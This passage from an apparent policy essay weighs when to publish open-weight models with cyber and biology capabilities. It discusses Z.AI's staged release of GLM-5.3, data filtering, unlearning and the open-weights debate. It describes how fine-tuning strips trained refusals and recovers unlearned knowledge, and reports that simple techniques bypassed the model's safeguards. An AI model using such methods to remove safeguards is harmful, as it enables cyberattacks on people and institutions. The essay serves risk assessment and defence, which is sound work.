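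Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful stage for deciding how large the margin should be, because customers will try things that the developer's testers didn't. In the invented example, the developer forecast that later methods would add 8 points. Suppose it offered hosted fine-tuning for a year and no customer got the model above 58. It might then cut the forecast to 4 points, which would raise the as-released threshold from 39 to 43 and reduce the margin from 41 points to 37. But the evidence would be weak, because the most dangerous attackers would avoid a service that records what they do.

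Staging access also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but each expansion of access also includes more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to follow one another quickly, or defenders will be learning from a weaker model than attackers already have.

Thinking Machines says the sequence doesn't automatically end with publication. It leaves four questions open: what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, which changes in capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until a developer answers these questions, it can easily end up moving a model to the next stage just because enough time has passed.

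### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release, which moves from security partners to a wider service and then to published weights. The reported dates suggest that the first two stages were less separate than this sequence implies.

| Date (2026) | Who could use the model | What Z.AI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Selected security partners and, by the next day, subscribers to its coding service | Test scores, including cyber capability, and a list of software flaws its models had found |
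| Before 25 August | Customers of its programming interface | Prices |
| 25 August | Anyone who could download and run it | The weights and a model card |

ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that coding subscribers already had access, at most a day after the partners' access was announced. Subscribers may have had a restricted version, since Baptista and Chen reported that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. A commentator quoted by Baptista and Chen believed that no Chinese developer had previously delayed publishing weights on stated safety grounds.

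That restriction could not last beyond 25 August. Axios noted that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model.

Z.AI's model card omits the results of the safety evaluations and an account of what the company changed because of them, the two things an outsider would most want to see. The card does include scores for coding, general tasks and hacking. Its ExploitGym results show why the release needed careful checking. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks, while its predecessor solved 39.

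Later outside tests give little sign that the delay produced durable safeguards. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular got GLM-5.3 to complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, and fairly simple techniques got around its safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor, but the lack of refusals in Irregular's tests also suggests that the safeguards were weak.

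Z.AI kept one legal control. The licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to undergo a security review by Z.AI if their revenue exceeds a set level, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. The review could matter because a model with about 750 billion parameters needs expensive hardware, so many people will use it through such companies. The licence won't stop an attacker who can afford the hardware and ignores the terms.

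### Safeguards that survive publication

A safeguard can justify a smaller margin only if an attacker who has the weights can't easily remove it. Such an attacker can run the model without any filters around it, and can almost as easily use fine-tuning to switch off trained refusals and expose the knowledge behind them. The best candidate so far is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, because fine-tuning can't expose knowledge that the model never acquired.

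O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They filtered the data by flagging documents with a keyword search and then judging those with a classifier, which took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods applied after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

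The result is limited because the models were far smaller than GLM-5.3 and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information provided to it, for example through a search tool.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also OpenAI's gpt-oss, where it seemed to make little difference. They conclude that the effects of filtering last when it removes material on a whole field of science or engineering, but that it works poorly for a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as toxic language. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* work, so their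 favourable reading of it isn't independent.

Suppose filtering lowered the as-released score in the invented example from 50 to 48 and cut the gain from fine-tuning from 8 points to 2. The as-released threshold would rise to 60 − 2 − 5 − 8 = 45 and the margin would shrink from 41 points to 35, but the model would still fail by 3 points. The tester should also give the filtered model a search tool and the removed documents. If those restored the 8 points that filtering had removed, the developer would have no reason to reduce the margin.

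Filtering is harder for cyber capability than for dangerous biology, which depends partly on specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software that programmers use to write and repair it, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

A model can also learn to hack by practice, as GLM-5.3 did in the later training that distinguishes it from GLM-5.2. Z.AI trained it to write code and find flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them. Filtering the documents used in the first stage of training would not have prevented this practice. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on software works, so a model can try many attacks quickly, whereas most biological experiments need a laboratory.

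Other methods are meant to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a safeguard nearly as much work as training the model again. Unlearning is meant to erase the knowledge itself. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that attackers have recovered it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They add that the usual tests can make such defences look more durable than they are. A developer should therefore not reduce its margin for one of these methods until a capable outside team has tried to break it.

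A newer idea is to put selected capabilities into separate modules during training and leave those modules out of the published weights. The developer could then keep a hacking module on its own servers for vetted defenders. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale, and it may run into the same difficulty of separating hacking from programming. Encryption that lets a model run only with an authorised key is even further from use at the frontier, and it would remove much of the independence that people value in open weights.

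### Whether open models strengthen defenders

If publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, a release raises the safeguard threshold as well as using up some of the room below it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from a group of companies dated 24 July 2026, makes roughly this claim. It concedes that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, as happens with open-source software.

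The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Developers can fix a flaw in an open-source program, and everyone who installs the fix is safer. The developer of a published model can also issue a safer version after someone finds that the model will help with an attack, but the attacker will keep the old one.

Z.AI's bug-hunting is better evidence. The company says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, one of them in code written four decades ago. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This work is useful if maintainers fix the flaws, but the count doesn't show how many have done so. The benefits don't depend on open weights, because Z.AI announced the flaws before it published GLM-5.3 and can run the scans itself. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model after closed ones refused to help is a stronger case for publication.

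OpenAI signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". One can support open weights in general and still oppose the most dangerous releases, but that requires deciding where the threshold should be.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days. He said his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best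 case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived within about a year of the outbreak but took much longer to reach most of the world.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that open models need, so commercial interests don't settle the matter. The disagreement is mostly about how fast defences can spread. A software fix can spread faster than a vaccine, even if hospitals take months to install it, because someone has to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine.

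Amodei wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release. Such testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not whether hospitals have installed their updates or whether a DNA supplier checks its customers. Evidence that defences are ready has to come from testing the defences themselves.

For cyber capability, a red team could use the fine-tuned model to attack realistic networks defended by their normal staff and security tools, and record how often the defenders stopped it in time. Repeating the attacks against the previous year's defences would show how much that rate had changed. Regulators could also measure how long the slowest tenth of hospitals take to install an important security fix. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so results like Kimi K3's don't show how often defenders would stop an attack.

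For biology, investigators could send disguised orders for dangerous DNA sequences to suppliers around the world and count how many shipped them. They would need to check the worst suppliers as well as the average. If suppliers handling 90% of orders screened them properly, an informed attacker would use one of the others, and the screening might prevent far less than the 81% of harm needed to raise the threshold by 12 points. Health agencies could also run exercises to measure how long it takes to detect an outbreak and deliver the first million doses of a vaccine.

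The thresholds for hacking and biology could easily differ. Suppose better cyber defences justified a safeguard threshold of 72 for hacking while the threshold for biology stayed at 60. A model with an adjusted score of 71 in both would pass on hacking but fail on biology, and the developer could not publish it because the same weights contain both abilities. Filtering could help here, since it seems to work best in biology, where defences take longest to build. It is less promising for hacking, so the developer would have to rely more on how quickly defenders can fix their systems.
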